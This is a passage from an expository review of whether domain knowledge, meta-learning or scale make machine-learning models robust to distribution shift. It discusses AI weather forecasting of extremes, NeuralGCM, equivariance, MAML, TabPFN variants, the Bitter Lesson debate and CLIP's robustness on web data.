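Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, an early model. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluates newer ones. For 41 cyclones of 2025, WeatherNext 2 gave the observed positions a higher probability than ECMWF's physical ensemble did in about 90% of cases. Its peak winds were too weak, as were those of the operational version of GenCast (the model behind WeatherGen), while the physical ensemble's average error in peak wind was below 10%. In WeatherNext 2's forecasts, storms with stronger winds tended to have lower pressure, although no term in its training loss requires this. The rank correlation was −0.83, against −0.88 in ECMWF's operational analysis. The weak winds resemble those in ERA5, which is known to understate cyclone winds, so the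 models may have copied an error in their training data. Strong storms were not excluded from that data, so the study does not answer Sun and colleagues' question for the newer models.

Storm tracks are easier to predict than intensities, because ordinary large-scale winds steer even extreme storms. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather beat physical models on cyclone tracks overall from 2020 to 2024, but not on rare sudden turns such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

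### Keeping the solver and learning the rest

Physical weather models use well-established equations for large-scale flow, but clouds, radiation and turbulence involve processes much smaller than a grid cell, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas that they tune by hand. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) describes NeuralGCM, which replaces only these formulas. A conventional solver computes the flow, and a neural network computes the effect of the small-scale processes on each vertical column of air. Using the same network for every column on Earth builds in a symmetry, because it assumes that clouds form by the same rules everywhere.

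The solver is written so that training can trace forecast errors back through hundreds of simulation steps to the network's weights. The network therefore learns to correct the solver's actual behaviour, whereas earlier hybrids trained the learned part separately and often became unstable when modellers combined the two. The method is delicate, and Kochkov and colleagues had to begin with six-hour forecasts and lengthen them gradually to five days because the untrained model was not accurate enough to start with longer ones.

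In forecasts for 2020, NeuralGCM and GraphCast had the lowest errors one to three days ahead, although NeuralGCM's grid was nearly three times as coarse. NeuralGCM's ensemble version had lower errors than ECMWF's ensemble for almost all variables and lead times. The most relevant test for distribution shift trained versions of both models on data up to 2017 and scored them on each year from 2018 to 2022. GraphCast's error tended to rise with distance from the training period, whereas NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend. This is good evidence that NeuralGCM's solver helps with a gradual shift, but not that it helps with storms of unprecedented strength. NeuralGCM also underestimated extreme values of rainfall minus evaporation in the tropics. Sun and colleagues warn against assuming, without a test like theirs, that hybrids would do better on gray swans.

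A physical solver does not guarantee that every physical relation holds in the final forecast either. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) measures how far forecasts depart from two balances, compared with ERA5. The geostrophic balance, between pressure differences and the Earth's rotation, governs large-scale winds, and the hydrostatic balance is between the weight of the air and the change of pressure with height. The table gives the size of the discrepancy ten days ahead, where 0 would match ERA5.

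| Model | Geostrophic balance (m/s) | Hydrostatic balance (m²/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| HRES (physical) | 0.17 | 1.67 |
| NeuralGCM (hybrid) | 0.50 | 11.92 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.76 | 12.26 |
| GraphCast | 2.08 | 19.45 |
| Fuxi | 28.79 | 33.63 |

NeuralGCM is close to HRES on the first balance but only slightly better than Pangu-Weather on the second, although its solver assumes hydrostatic balance exactly. This may be because a partly learned step converts the solver's output to the levels forecasters use, and nothing forces that step to preserve the balance.

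### Build the symmetry in, or show it in the data?

The best-known case of developers removing a built-in symmetry is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Rotating a protein does not change its shape, and AlphaFold 2 computed the final structure with an equivariant module, meaning one with this symmetry built in. For AlphaFold 3 (2024), the developers replaced the module with a network that lacks this built-in symmetry and trained it on randomly rotated and shifted copies of each structure. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AlphaFold developers had found no benefit from equivariant architectures.

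AlphaFold 3 continues to use domain knowledge. The rotated copies in its training data express the same fact about proteins that the old module built into the architecture, and the model still compares a protein's sequence with those of its evolutionary relatives.

Brehmer and colleagues tested the choice directly on a simpler problem. A network is given the positions of rigid objects at two moments and predicts their positions at the next, after they fall and collide. Using 400,000 simulated scenes, they compared a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with a transformer equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections. The equivariant network was clearly better when there were few training scenes. Adding rotated copies to the standard network's data largely closed the gap, if it trained for enough passes over the data.

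With practically unlimited data, Brehmer and colleagues varied the computing budget by a factor of a thousand. The equivariant network had the lower error at every budget, by a similar factor each time. This counts against the common view that symmetries matter only when data are scarce. However, Brehmer and colleagues measured the budget in theoretical operations, and two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time. The equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently, so a team with fixed machine time might not see the advantage. The test scenes also came from the same simulator as the training scenes, so the study measures how efficiently each network learns but doesn't test how well it works on a different kind of data.

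Other evidence suggests that a learned symmetry is weaker away from the training data. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measured how closely image networks preserve symmetries such as small shifts. Every class of model preserved them less well on test images and out-of-distribution images than on its training images. Larger models, more data and better training could matter more than architecture. Even networks designed to be equivariant broke the symmetry, because some of their standard operations distort fine detail.

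*Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) shows the trade-off in a method that learns to draw samples from complicated probability distributions. One version treats a distribution and a magnified copy of it in the same way. It generalised better to modified families of distributions than a version without this constraint, but did somewhat worse on the training family. The unconstrained version had probably learned the typical scale of the training family, which was useful until the scale changed. Similarly, in the earlier lactate example, an input whose relation to the target can change improves predictions only while that relation lasts.

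A built-in symmetry has to hold for the problem. Colliding blocks behave the same way in every orientation only if the direction of gravity turns with them, so Brehmer and colleagues had to give their network that direction as an input. Without it, the network would have had to predict that blocks in an upside-down room still move towards the floor, now overhead. Reflection is a symmetry for the blocks, but a drug and its mirror image can act quite differently in the body, and a network that treated the two molecules alike could not predict the difference.

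### When the law is only roughly right

The value of a built-in law depends on its error and on the amount of relevant data. Suppose a formula gives a temperature 0.5 degrees too high, while single readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The formula's mean squared error is 0.25, and that of the average of n readings is 4/n, so the average is more accurate only with more than 16 readings. This calculation does not apply outside the range of the data, because more readings from the old conditions may not reduce the error in the new ones.

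A wrong law is also most dangerous outside the training data. Suppose somebody puts a lid on the coffee at minute 10 and halves the rate of cooling. At minute 30 the coffee will be 8 degrees above room temperature, but a physics-informed network with k = 0.1 will still predict 3. The network's training readings all date from before the lid, so they agree with its equation perfectly. Newton's law held throughout, but the constant k changed. A built-in equation therefore depends on the same assumption as a causal predictor, that the mechanism it describes stays the same.

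Physical weather models lose some accuracy even under ordinary conditions because their laws are approximate. The spread of ECMWF's ensemble was too narrow near the ground, mainly on the warm side, and Wessel and colleagues improved its forecasts of record heat by 14% with a simple statistical correction fitted to two earlier years. The AI models had learned such local regularities from data and had an even larger advantage.

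Physics can also supply examples missing from the training data. Zhang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both propose training AI models on simulated extremes as well, much as engineers add rotated copies of a protein. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) show one way to make them. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They searched for small changes to the preceding weather that would make a weather model steer the storm into the east coast of the United States, as Hurricane Sandy had gone in 2012. The simulated storm had a central pressure more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Sun and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to place such storms in realistic global weather without causing unphysical forecasts. A network trained on simulated storms would also learn the simulator's errors, as the roadside detector did when its training images came from a game engine.

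## Do meta-learned models hold up without domain input?

People can build known biases, such as physical laws and symmetries, into a model. Meta-learning instead gets a bias from data, by training a system on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from few examples. If each hospital is a task, a system trained on enough hospitals might learn how hospitals tend to differ without a doctor explaining it. Some researchers use meta-learning to find a good starting point for further training. Others train a network that takes a whole dataset as its input.

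### Learning where to start

In 2017 Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine proposed model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). It works with any model that learns by gradient descent, meaning repeated small changes to the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. MAML learns the parameters w from which such training should begin:

1. Take a training hospital h and make one small change to w, using a few of its records: wₕ = w − α × (slope of the error Rₕ at w), where α is the step size.
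2. Measure the error of wₕ on other records from the same hospital.
3. Do this for several hospitals, then change w so that the errors measured in step 2 become smaller.
4. Repeat until w stops improving.

A new hospital starts from w and makes the same kind of small change with its own records.

Suppose that severity equals lactate in hospital A and four times lactate in hospital B, with severity and lactate both measured as differences from the average patient's values. The variance of lactate is 1 in A and 2 in B. A model that predicts w × lactate then has a mean squared error of (w − 1)² in A and 2(w − 4)² in B. Ordinary training on equal numbers of records from each hospital gives w = 3, while MAML with a step size of ¼ gives w = 1. One gradient step from w = 1 leaves w at 1 in A and takes it to 4 in B, which is correct for both. One step from w = 3 also reaches 4 in B, but it reaches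 2 in A, where the correct value is 1.

Before that step, however, the starting point of 1 has an error of 18 in B, against 2 for the pooled rule. MAML therefore helps a hospital that can supply some outcomes of its own, but it may do harm in one that can't. It also moves the i.i.d. assumption from patients to hospitals, because it relies on new hospitals differing from one another in the way the training hospitals did. Few datasets contain enough hospitals to learn those differences well.

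### Using speed of learning to find causes

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, treated fast relearning as evidence that a system has the right causal parts, because a system with the right parts has to relearn only the part that changed.

The basic experiment has two variables, A and B, with ten possible values each, and A causes B. The causal model stores P(A) and P(B | A), and the other model stores P(B) and P(A | B). After plenty of training data, the two predict equally well. Then P(A) changes while P(B | A) stays the same. The causal model has to relearn only P(A), which takes 9 numbers, while the other has to relearn both of its distributions, which takes 99. In 10,000 simulated runs, the causal model adapted faster. Its advantage was largest within the first 10 to 20 new records and then shrank, because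 both models eventually reach the same accuracy.

To turn this into a learning method, Bengio and colleagues gave the system a degree of belief that A causes B. After each change of distribution, the system compares the probabilities that the two models gave the new records while adapting, and shifts its belief towards the one that gave the higher probability. If the belief is 50% and the A-causes-B model gave the records 7.4 times the probability that its rival did, Bayes' theorem puts the belief at 88%, and the system moves part of the way there. The belief settled on the correct direction within 500 such episodes, without anyone specifying which mechanism had changed.

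The method depends on which distribution changes, though. If P(B | A) had changed instead of P(A), the causal model would have had to relearn 90 numbers and the other model 99, so the two would have adapted at nearly the same speed. The method thus relies on the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis and on the changes falling on small mechanisms. It also needs named variables, although in one test the system recovered A and B from two sensor readings that mixed them. That test required it to learn only one number, the angle of a rotation. All the data were simulated, and Bengio and colleagues describe the work as a first step in very simple settings.

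In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues used no special objective. They trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, by rewarding it for good choices in many small problems, each with a causal structure. The trained network could then draw causal inferences in new problems, including from observations alone. This is consistent with Pearl's claim that observations alone cannot answer questions about interventions, because the rewards during training depended on the effects of interventions, so the network could learn what kinds of causal structure to expect. The result shows that a network can learn causal reasoning from a suitable family of problems, but not whether anyone can generate such a family for hospitals.

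### A network that reads a whole dataset

A prior-data fitted network (PFN) practises on artificial datasets. TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues at the University of Freiburg introduced in 2022, applies the idea to tables. Its developers train it as follows:

1. Draw a process for generating data at random from a prior, a probability distribution over such processes.
2. Use the process to generate a table with inputs and labels, and hide some of the labels.
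3. Give the whole table to a transformer, which outputs probabilities for the hidden labels.
4. Adjust the transformer's weights to raise the probability it gave to the true labels.
5. Repeat with millions of new tables.

The weights then stay fixed. A hospital enters its training records along with data on the patients whose outcomes it wants to predict, and gets predictions in one pass. Solving a task from examples in the input, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning.

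Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, give the quantity that a trained PFN approximates. If θ is a data-generating process and D the records with known labels, it is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

This is the Bayesian prediction, an average of the predictions from every process in the prior, weighted by how well each process explains the records. The network never computes these weights explicitly. Suppose the prior contains two kinds of hospital, equally common. In one, 80% of patients with high lactate die, and in the other 20% do. The network receives the record of one such patient, who died, and must predict the outcome for a second at the same hospital. Of all the practice tables in which the first patient died, 80% come from the first kind of hospital, so the second patient dies in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Training rewards the network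 most for answering 68%, which is what Bayes' theorem gives.

The same example shows how much the prediction depends on the prior. In a real hospital where 60% of these patients die, the network's prediction would approach 80% as records accumulated, because the prior contains no hospital with a 60% death rate. TabPFN's prior is much broader, but people still decided what it contains.

### Whose knowledge is in the prior?

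The user of TabPFN supplies no domain knowledge beyond a choice of columns, but the developers use structural causal models to generate the tables it is trained on. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The program draws a random causal graph, represents each variable by several numbers, and connects these with random weights and nonlinear functions. It adds fresh noise for every row. It then picks some of the numbers at random as input columns and another as the target, and leaves out the rest. The target can therefore be a cause of some inputs and an effect of others, and hidden confounders are common.

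TabPFN's prior resembles Pearl's template and the weak, generic assumptions of Schölkopf and colleagues, and it contains no medical knowledge. In that sense it is more a generic form of causal knowledge than an alternative to such knowledge, and people did supply it, though only once.

But the developers use this knowledge for a task that doesn't require it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that in each practice table, the labelled rows and the rows to be predicted come from the same process. The best prediction therefore uses every association in the table, whether or not it would survive a shift, so practising on causal models doesn't train a PFN to give causes priority over other associations. In the earlier lactate example, an ideal PFN with many records from one hospital would arrive at the same rule as least squares and fail in the same way where the relation between sepsis and lactate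 reversed.

The network may still pick up causal information. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025), by researchers at Freiburg and at Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, tested this in version 2. The researchers froze the model's weights and trained a second network to predict the causal graph from TabPFN's internal activity. On 500 simulated datasets with 5 to 20 variables, this worked better than three statistical methods and, on one of two measures, nearly as well as a network built for the task. Activity in the middle layers was the most useful. The results were worse when the researchers gave TabPFN random weights or deliberately altered its weights to make it predict less well.

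This is moderate evidence that TabPFN represents something about causes. Half of the records in each test dataset came from interventions, which the researchers had marked, so the system had more than observational data to work from. The researchers also found that the design of the second network mattered about as much as TabPFN itself, and they didn't examine whether TabPFN uses this causal information when it predicts.

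### Practising on a changing world

If the fault is that the practice tables never change, one remedy is to train on tables that do, as Helli and colleagues did in Drift-Resilient TabPFN. Each of their practice tables covers a series of periods. The program selects a few of the causal graph's arrows, and a second random causal model, which takes the period as input, sets their strengths in each period. Because the targets and the changing arrows sit at random places in the graph, covariate, label and concept shift all occur. The network gets the early periods with their labels and has to predict the labels in later ones. They trained it on about 31 million such tables.

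In one illustration, three clusters of points drift across a plane over time. After seeing four periods, the network correctly placed the boundaries between the clusters in unseen periods, and seeing more periods helped little. The ordinary TabPFN mostly kept the old boundaries and needed many more periods to do as well.

Helli and colleagues then evaluated the network on 18 small datasets, eight of them synthetic, training on earlier periods and testing on later ones. The baselines included the ordinary TabPFN, three kinds of boosted trees and about a dozen methods for distribution shift. The table gives accuracy and AUROC as percentages for the later periods.

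| Test data | Accuracy, best rival | Accuracy, Drift-Resilient | AUROC, best rival | AUROC, Drift-Resilient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 synthetic datasets | 66.5 | 75.4 | 74.9 | 84.4 |
| 10 real datasets | 71.2 | 73.6 | 82.0 | 82.2 |
| All 18 | 68.8 | 74.4 | 78.6 | 83.2 |

Over all 18 datasets, the shift gap in AUROC was 10.0 points, compared with 14.9 for the ordinary TabPFN given the period as an extra column. Most of the improvement comes from the synthetic datasets, which change in regular ways, such as two crescents of points that rotate by 18 degrees per period. On the real datasets, AUROC rose by 0.2 points, less than the variation between training runs. Accuracy improved by 2.4 points, and the predicted probabilities matched the actual frequencies better. Helli and colleagues suggest that real shifts are harder to extrapolate because several things change at once.

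A version of IRM adapted to time scored an AUROC of about 64, while an ordinary neural network trained by ERM scored 67 to 69. The datasets were small, which puts any network trained from scratch at a disadvantage against one pretrained on millions of tables.

The method also needs one piece of domain knowledge, an ordering along which the data drift, which can be time or any other ordered quantity. Three of the eight real datasets that Helli and colleagues used for tuning treat age groups as time periods, and another uses a flight's departure hour. When the researchers blurred the periods in the practice tables, for instance by merging some or adding noise, results on the tuning datasets became worse overall.

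The method hasn't helped with kinds of shift it wasn't trained on. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 14 datasets, including PACS and Waterbirds, whose shifts have no obvious order in time. Performance on the shifted data was on average 1.4 points lower than with the ordinary prior, and 2.2 points lower on the datasets where the shift did serious harm. The prior assumes that a few causal strengths drift gradually, which doesn't describe the change from photographs to sketches in PACS, so it is little help there.

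### Tests on other shifts

Researchers now call TabPFN and similar networks tabular foundation models. A foundation model is a large model trained once on broad data and then used for many tasks. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) compared nine tabular foundation models on three TableShift tasks. One task is to predict whether borrowers will repay a home-equity loan (HELOC). Another is to predict whether a child has a high blood lead level, with the environments divided by household poverty. The third is to predict whether Americans vote, with training data from outside the South and test data from the South.

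The shift gaps in AUROC ranged from 0.3 to 6.0 points, with the largest for blood lead and the smallest for voting, and they appeared in every family of models. Models that did better in the training environment mostly did better in the new one too, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Loza and colleagues conclude that these models have no inherent robustness to distribution shift. Their article isn't entirely consistent on this, because it also mentions slightly negative gaps, where some models did better in the new environment on some tasks.

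The loan results are especially uncertain. AUROC in the training environment was measured on only 278 records, so a score of about 72 has a standard error of roughly three points. Loza and colleagues describe this task as label shift, but label shift alone leaves AUROC unchanged, so any real gap in AUROC between environments would mean that something else had changed as well.

Loza and colleagues also report an average gap of 1.9 points for models they list as trained on real tables (TabPFN versions 2, 2.5, 2.6 and 3, and Google's TabFM), against 1.2 for models trained on synthetic tables. At least two of the five models in the first group don't belong there. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* states that the 2025 version of TabPFN, which is version 2, trained only on synthetic data. Loza and colleagues write, a few paragraphs after labelling TabFM as trained on real data, that it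 trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets generated by causal models. We therefore can't use the comparison to judge whether training on real or synthetic data makes models more robust. The groups also cover different tasks, because TabFM and LimiX, one of the models in the synthetic group, needed too much memory to run on the voting data.

The study also did not test boosted trees or other conventional models on the same splits. It shows that meta-learned models lose accuracy when the environment changes, but not whether they lose more or less than a model trained from scratch.

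Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, did include conventional models, and they made the shift deliberately harmful. To each of four datasets they added an artificial feature that averaged 1 for people with the outcome and 0 for everyone else. In the test data its average for people with the outcome was −1. The table gives accuracy on the test data in per cent. (A random forest averages the answers of many decision trees.)

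| Dataset | TabPFN | Random forest | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart (heart disease) | 87 | 68 | 54 | 49 |
| Bank (bank customers) | 97 | 94 | 93 | 90 |
| Adult (income) | 75 | 77 | 74 | 74 |
| Law (law students) | 21 | 56 | 23 | 19 |

The Heart result supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion that causal pre-training makes TabPFN robust to spurious correlations, but on Law TabPFN did far worse than the random forest. A simpler explanation for both results is that the datasets differ in how informative their genuine columns are. Without the artificial feature, TabPFN's accuracy was 96% on Heart and 99% on Bank, so the genuine columns there nearly determine the answer and can outweigh one misleading column. Where the genuine columns are less informative, a model that uses all the evidence will follow the artificial feature. The Adult result is weak evidence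 either way, because the feature misleads only about people who have the outcome. About three quarters of the people in that dataset don't, so a model that relied heavily on the feature would still score about 75%.

Users may not notice such failures, because a PFN returns predictions for shifted data as it does for any other. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose an alarm that needs no outcomes from the new hospital. It briefly retrains the last part of the network to stay correct on labelled patients from the old hospital while contradicting its own first predictions for the new ones. These two aims conflict if the new patients resemble the old, so the error on the old patients stays high. If the new patients are different, the network can meet both aims and that error falls. The alarm goes off when the error is lower than in nearly all of a series of trial runs on the old hospital's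 own patients.

On the 14 datasets, the alarm matched or beat 15 other detectors when the shift was harmful, and it gave fewer false alarms when the shift was harmless. The proof that it works covers only very large shifts, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the proof's condition did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks they checked. Because the alarm checks only the inputs, it can also miss a concept shift, such as the reversal of albumin's relation to death between Boston and Dresden.

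### Networks that estimate the effects of interventions

A PFN can also be trained to answer causal questions. Because the developers generate the practice tables themselves, they can run each causal model twice, once with a treatment and once without, and train the network to predict the difference. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) introduces networks of this kind. With traditional methods, an analyst must propose a causal mechanism, choose a matching estimator and fit it for each new problem. A causal foundation model takes the records as input and returns an estimate without further training. This matters for robustness when a new environment differs in who gets a treatment, as in the earlier example of hospitals with different rules for prescribing aspirin.

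Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction*, built a model that can also use a causal graph if the user has one. They gave it the true graph for only half of the training questions, so it learned to work with or without one. It also outputs an estimate of the graph, including which pairs of variables have a hidden common cause.

The sepsis example shows why a graph should help. Two models with opposite arrows between sepsis and lactate fitted the same records, but they give expected severities of 0 and 2.5 after an intervention that sets lactate to 3. If a network's prior treats the two models as equally likely, the records cannot change that, and its average prediction is 1.25, which is wrong under either model. A doctor who knows that sepsis raises lactate, and not the reverse, can correct the prediction to 0. Zhu and colleagues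 prove more generally that, for an ideal Bayesian predictor, adding the true graph never increases the average loss and reduces it only if the graph supplies information that the records do not.

They tested the network on 500 simulated datasets that used a kind of function absent from its training. The table gives mean squared errors with 1,024 records per dataset.

| Question | Best rival | Without the graph | With the true graph |
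|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with no intervention | 0.565 | 0.537 | 0.538 |
| Outcome under an intervention | 0.885 | 0.765 | 0.739 |
| Counterfactual outcome | none available | 0.607 | 0.572 |

The graph made no difference to ordinary prediction, as Pearl's ladder would suggest, but it reduced the error by about 3% for interventions and 6% for counterfactuals. For interventions, meta-learning contributed more than the graph, since the network without a graph already had an error 14% below its best rival's. However, most of the rivals were at a disadvantage because they were standard methods that assume no hidden confounders, and the simulated data could contain some.

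On two datasets about real subjects, online sales and law-school admissions, the graph's benefit was inconsistent. For sales, the error under interventions rose slightly, from 0.455 to 0.463, while the counterfactual error fell from 0.505 to 0.502. For admissions, the error under interventions fell from 0.904 to 0.896, but the counterfactual error rose from 0.124 to 0.145. A wrong graph is unlikely to be the reason, because software simulated the counterfactual outcomes from an accepted graph for each dataset. The theorem describes an ideal predictor's average performance over the whole prior, and a trained network can fall short of that on a single table.

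All of these networks still need assumptions about how the records arose. The most common is that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared. Stith and colleagues note that nobody can test this in practice. If doctors gave a drug to the patients who looked most ill but did not record how ill they looked, a network that relies on this assumption will underestimate the drug's benefit. More records of the same kind would not reveal the error, but a doctor who was there could explain how the patients were chosen.

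## Do scale and varied data replace domain knowledge?

In meta-learning, someone still has to decide what the practice tasks contain. The developers of general-purpose models make fewer such decisions. They collect as many images or as much text as they can and train one large model on all of it. If such models stay accurate in new environments, a hospital may be better off using one than drawing a causal graph.

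### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for relying on scale is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computation have ended up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. During a single research project, the available computation looks fixed, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. Slightly later, much more computation becomes available, and systems designed around human knowledge are often poorly suited to using it.

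Sutton describes the same sequence in several fields. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which helps at first. Later the system stops improving, and a breakthrough comes from search or learning on a larger scale. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to exploit the special structure of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, when programs succeeded through search and learning from self-play. In a speech-recognition competition of the 1970s, statistical methods beat those based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods for discovering structure and leave out their own ideas about space, objects or symmetries.

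Sutton's claim is about performance over decades, and he doesn't discuss distribution shift. Chess and Go are also unusually favourable cases for it, because their rules never change and a program can generate as many games as its computation allows, all under the rules that will apply in a match. A hospital can't get data on more patients by adding computation. People also gave the early programs the rules, which specify exactly what every move does. The equivalent for a doctor would be a complete causal model of the patient.

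### Was the knowledge ever left out?

Sutton's example from vision contains an exception to his own advice. He writes that modern networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", but convolution is itself a symmetry that people designed into the network. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this his first objection in *A Better Lesson*, his reply a week later. He thought it would be pedantic to make a network learn that objects can appear anywhere, and that doing so would make training many times more expensive.

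Brooks also argued that human work left out of the network is done elsewhere instead. A network for self-driving cars had misread a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed-limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and speed-limit signs are white, and they can recognise colours in different kinds of light. Engineers could collect and label enough images for a network to learn the same thing. Brooks considered it "sleight of hand" to call this learning without human knowledge, because the engineers would be putting their knowledge into the images and labels instead of the network.

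The objection is fair, but much of Sutton's argument still holds. If a day spent collecting images improves a model more than a day spent designing a colour detector, and the images also help with many other tasks, then collecting images is the better use of people's time. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts that people will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but it expects the system to keep benefiting from a focus on proteins. AlphaFold 3 fits this description because it dropped a built-in symmetry but still trained on proteins.

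According to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review, most of the debate over whether the benefit of built-in structure fades with scale has consisted of assertions and isolated demonstrations rather than measurements. The best measurements it reports concern neural networks that predict the forces between atoms. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fitted scaling laws, formulas for how a model's error falls as its scale grows, and found that the exponent depends on the architecture. Networks that respect the physical symmetries kept their advantage as scale increased. If one network's error falls as N^−0.4 and another's as N^−0.3, where N is the scale, a thousandfold increase in N divides the first error by about 16 and the second by about 8. However, the symmetry in this problem is unambiguous, and the review found no comparable measurement for language models.

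*Epistemic Compression* (2026) raises the objection most relevant to robustness. It argues that scaling laws describe performance on a fixed distribution and don't apply to a shifted one, and that simple methods that encode domain knowledge beat raw computation when data is finite and changing. The first point also limits the guarantee for ordinary training, but the second is too general. Restricting models to known causes lowered accuracy on the tabular datasets that Nastl and Hardt tested, and the physical weather models beat the learned ones on some extremes and lost on others.

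### What made CLIP robust?

The strongest early evidence that scale helps with shifts came from images. In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP, trained on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training makes the two lists similar if the image and text belong together, and dissimilar if they don't. To classify a photograph, a user compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest match.

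Researchers usually measure such models on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, and on variants of it. ImageNetV2 is a new test set made by repeating the original collection procedure. Most models trained on ImageNet lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on it, whereas CLIP lost 6. CLIP also lost less on sketches, artistic renditions, and photographs of objects in unusual positions. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), years of research on algorithms had produced no such gain on ImageNetV2.

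A fair comparison has to allow for accuracy on the line, so Fang and colleagues use a measure called effective robustness,

ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_ImageNet(f)),

where β is the line through the ordinary ImageNet models. If models with 75% on ImageNet usually get 63% on the new test set, and another model with 75% gets 69%, its effective robustness is 6 points.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes.

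| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | Earlier studies trained on random subsets of the same data | Accuracy changed, effective robustness did not |
| Captions during training | Train on the same 463,622 ImageNet photographs, with their original captions or with class labels | Both kinds of model followed much the same line, far below CLIP |
| Text prompts when classifying | Try over a hundred combinations of phrases and class names | No gain beyond what mixing in random guesses would give |
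| CLIP's type of training objective | Train on ImageNet with similar objectives | Little or no effective robustness |
| Which images are in the training data | Train on nearly 15 million Flickr images without a language model | About as robust as CLIP trained on the same images |

For the last test, the researchers trained a network on the Flickr images without their captions. They then labelled 1.7 million of the images by searching the titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet classes, and trained the network further on those. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. CLIP, trained on the same images with their captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Captions therefore helped indirectly, because they let OpenAI use web images that nobody had sorted into classes.

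Fang and colleagues attribute the robustness to a more diverse training distribution. Their experiments are better evidence for the effect of the training distribution than for the effect of diversity, because they compared different collections of images and did not vary diversity while holding everything else fixed. A collection could also improve robustness because it resembles the test images.

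### Were the new images really new?

Sketches look unlike most ImageNet images, but they are common on the web. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million web images. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches, against 0.04% for ImageNet. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified 69% of the duplicated sketches, but only 35% of those with no close counterpart.

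They then removed 8.3 million images from a version of the training data with 201 million, so that no remaining image was more similar to a test sketch than that sketch's closest match in ImageNet. A new CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would have scored about 14%. Near-copies therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage. But removing a drawing of a dog could leave a drawing of a cat in the data, so the model could still learn what drawings look like.

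In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tried to remove all renditions from the training data. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous cases, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 7.9% of the web images, about 16 million, were renditions. The 2023 study's dataset with near-copies of all six test sets removed still contained at least 12 million. The researchers then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only, and it did significantly worse on renditions. The sorting was imperfect, but any renditions left in by mistake would have helped the model, so this error can't explain the drop. They conclude that training on web data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization".

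"Illusion" is a harsh word for someone who wants a model to recognise sketches. CLIP does recognise them, and its users needn't care that it had seen others in training. The result matters for environments that the web doesn't cover. Varied data helped largely because the supposedly new environment was already in the training data, and Schölkopf and colleagues said nobody can check that kind of coverage in advance. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) also found, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues summarise it, that a model trained on several sources has an effective robustness between those of models trained on each source alone, so adding a poor source to a good one can make a model less robust.

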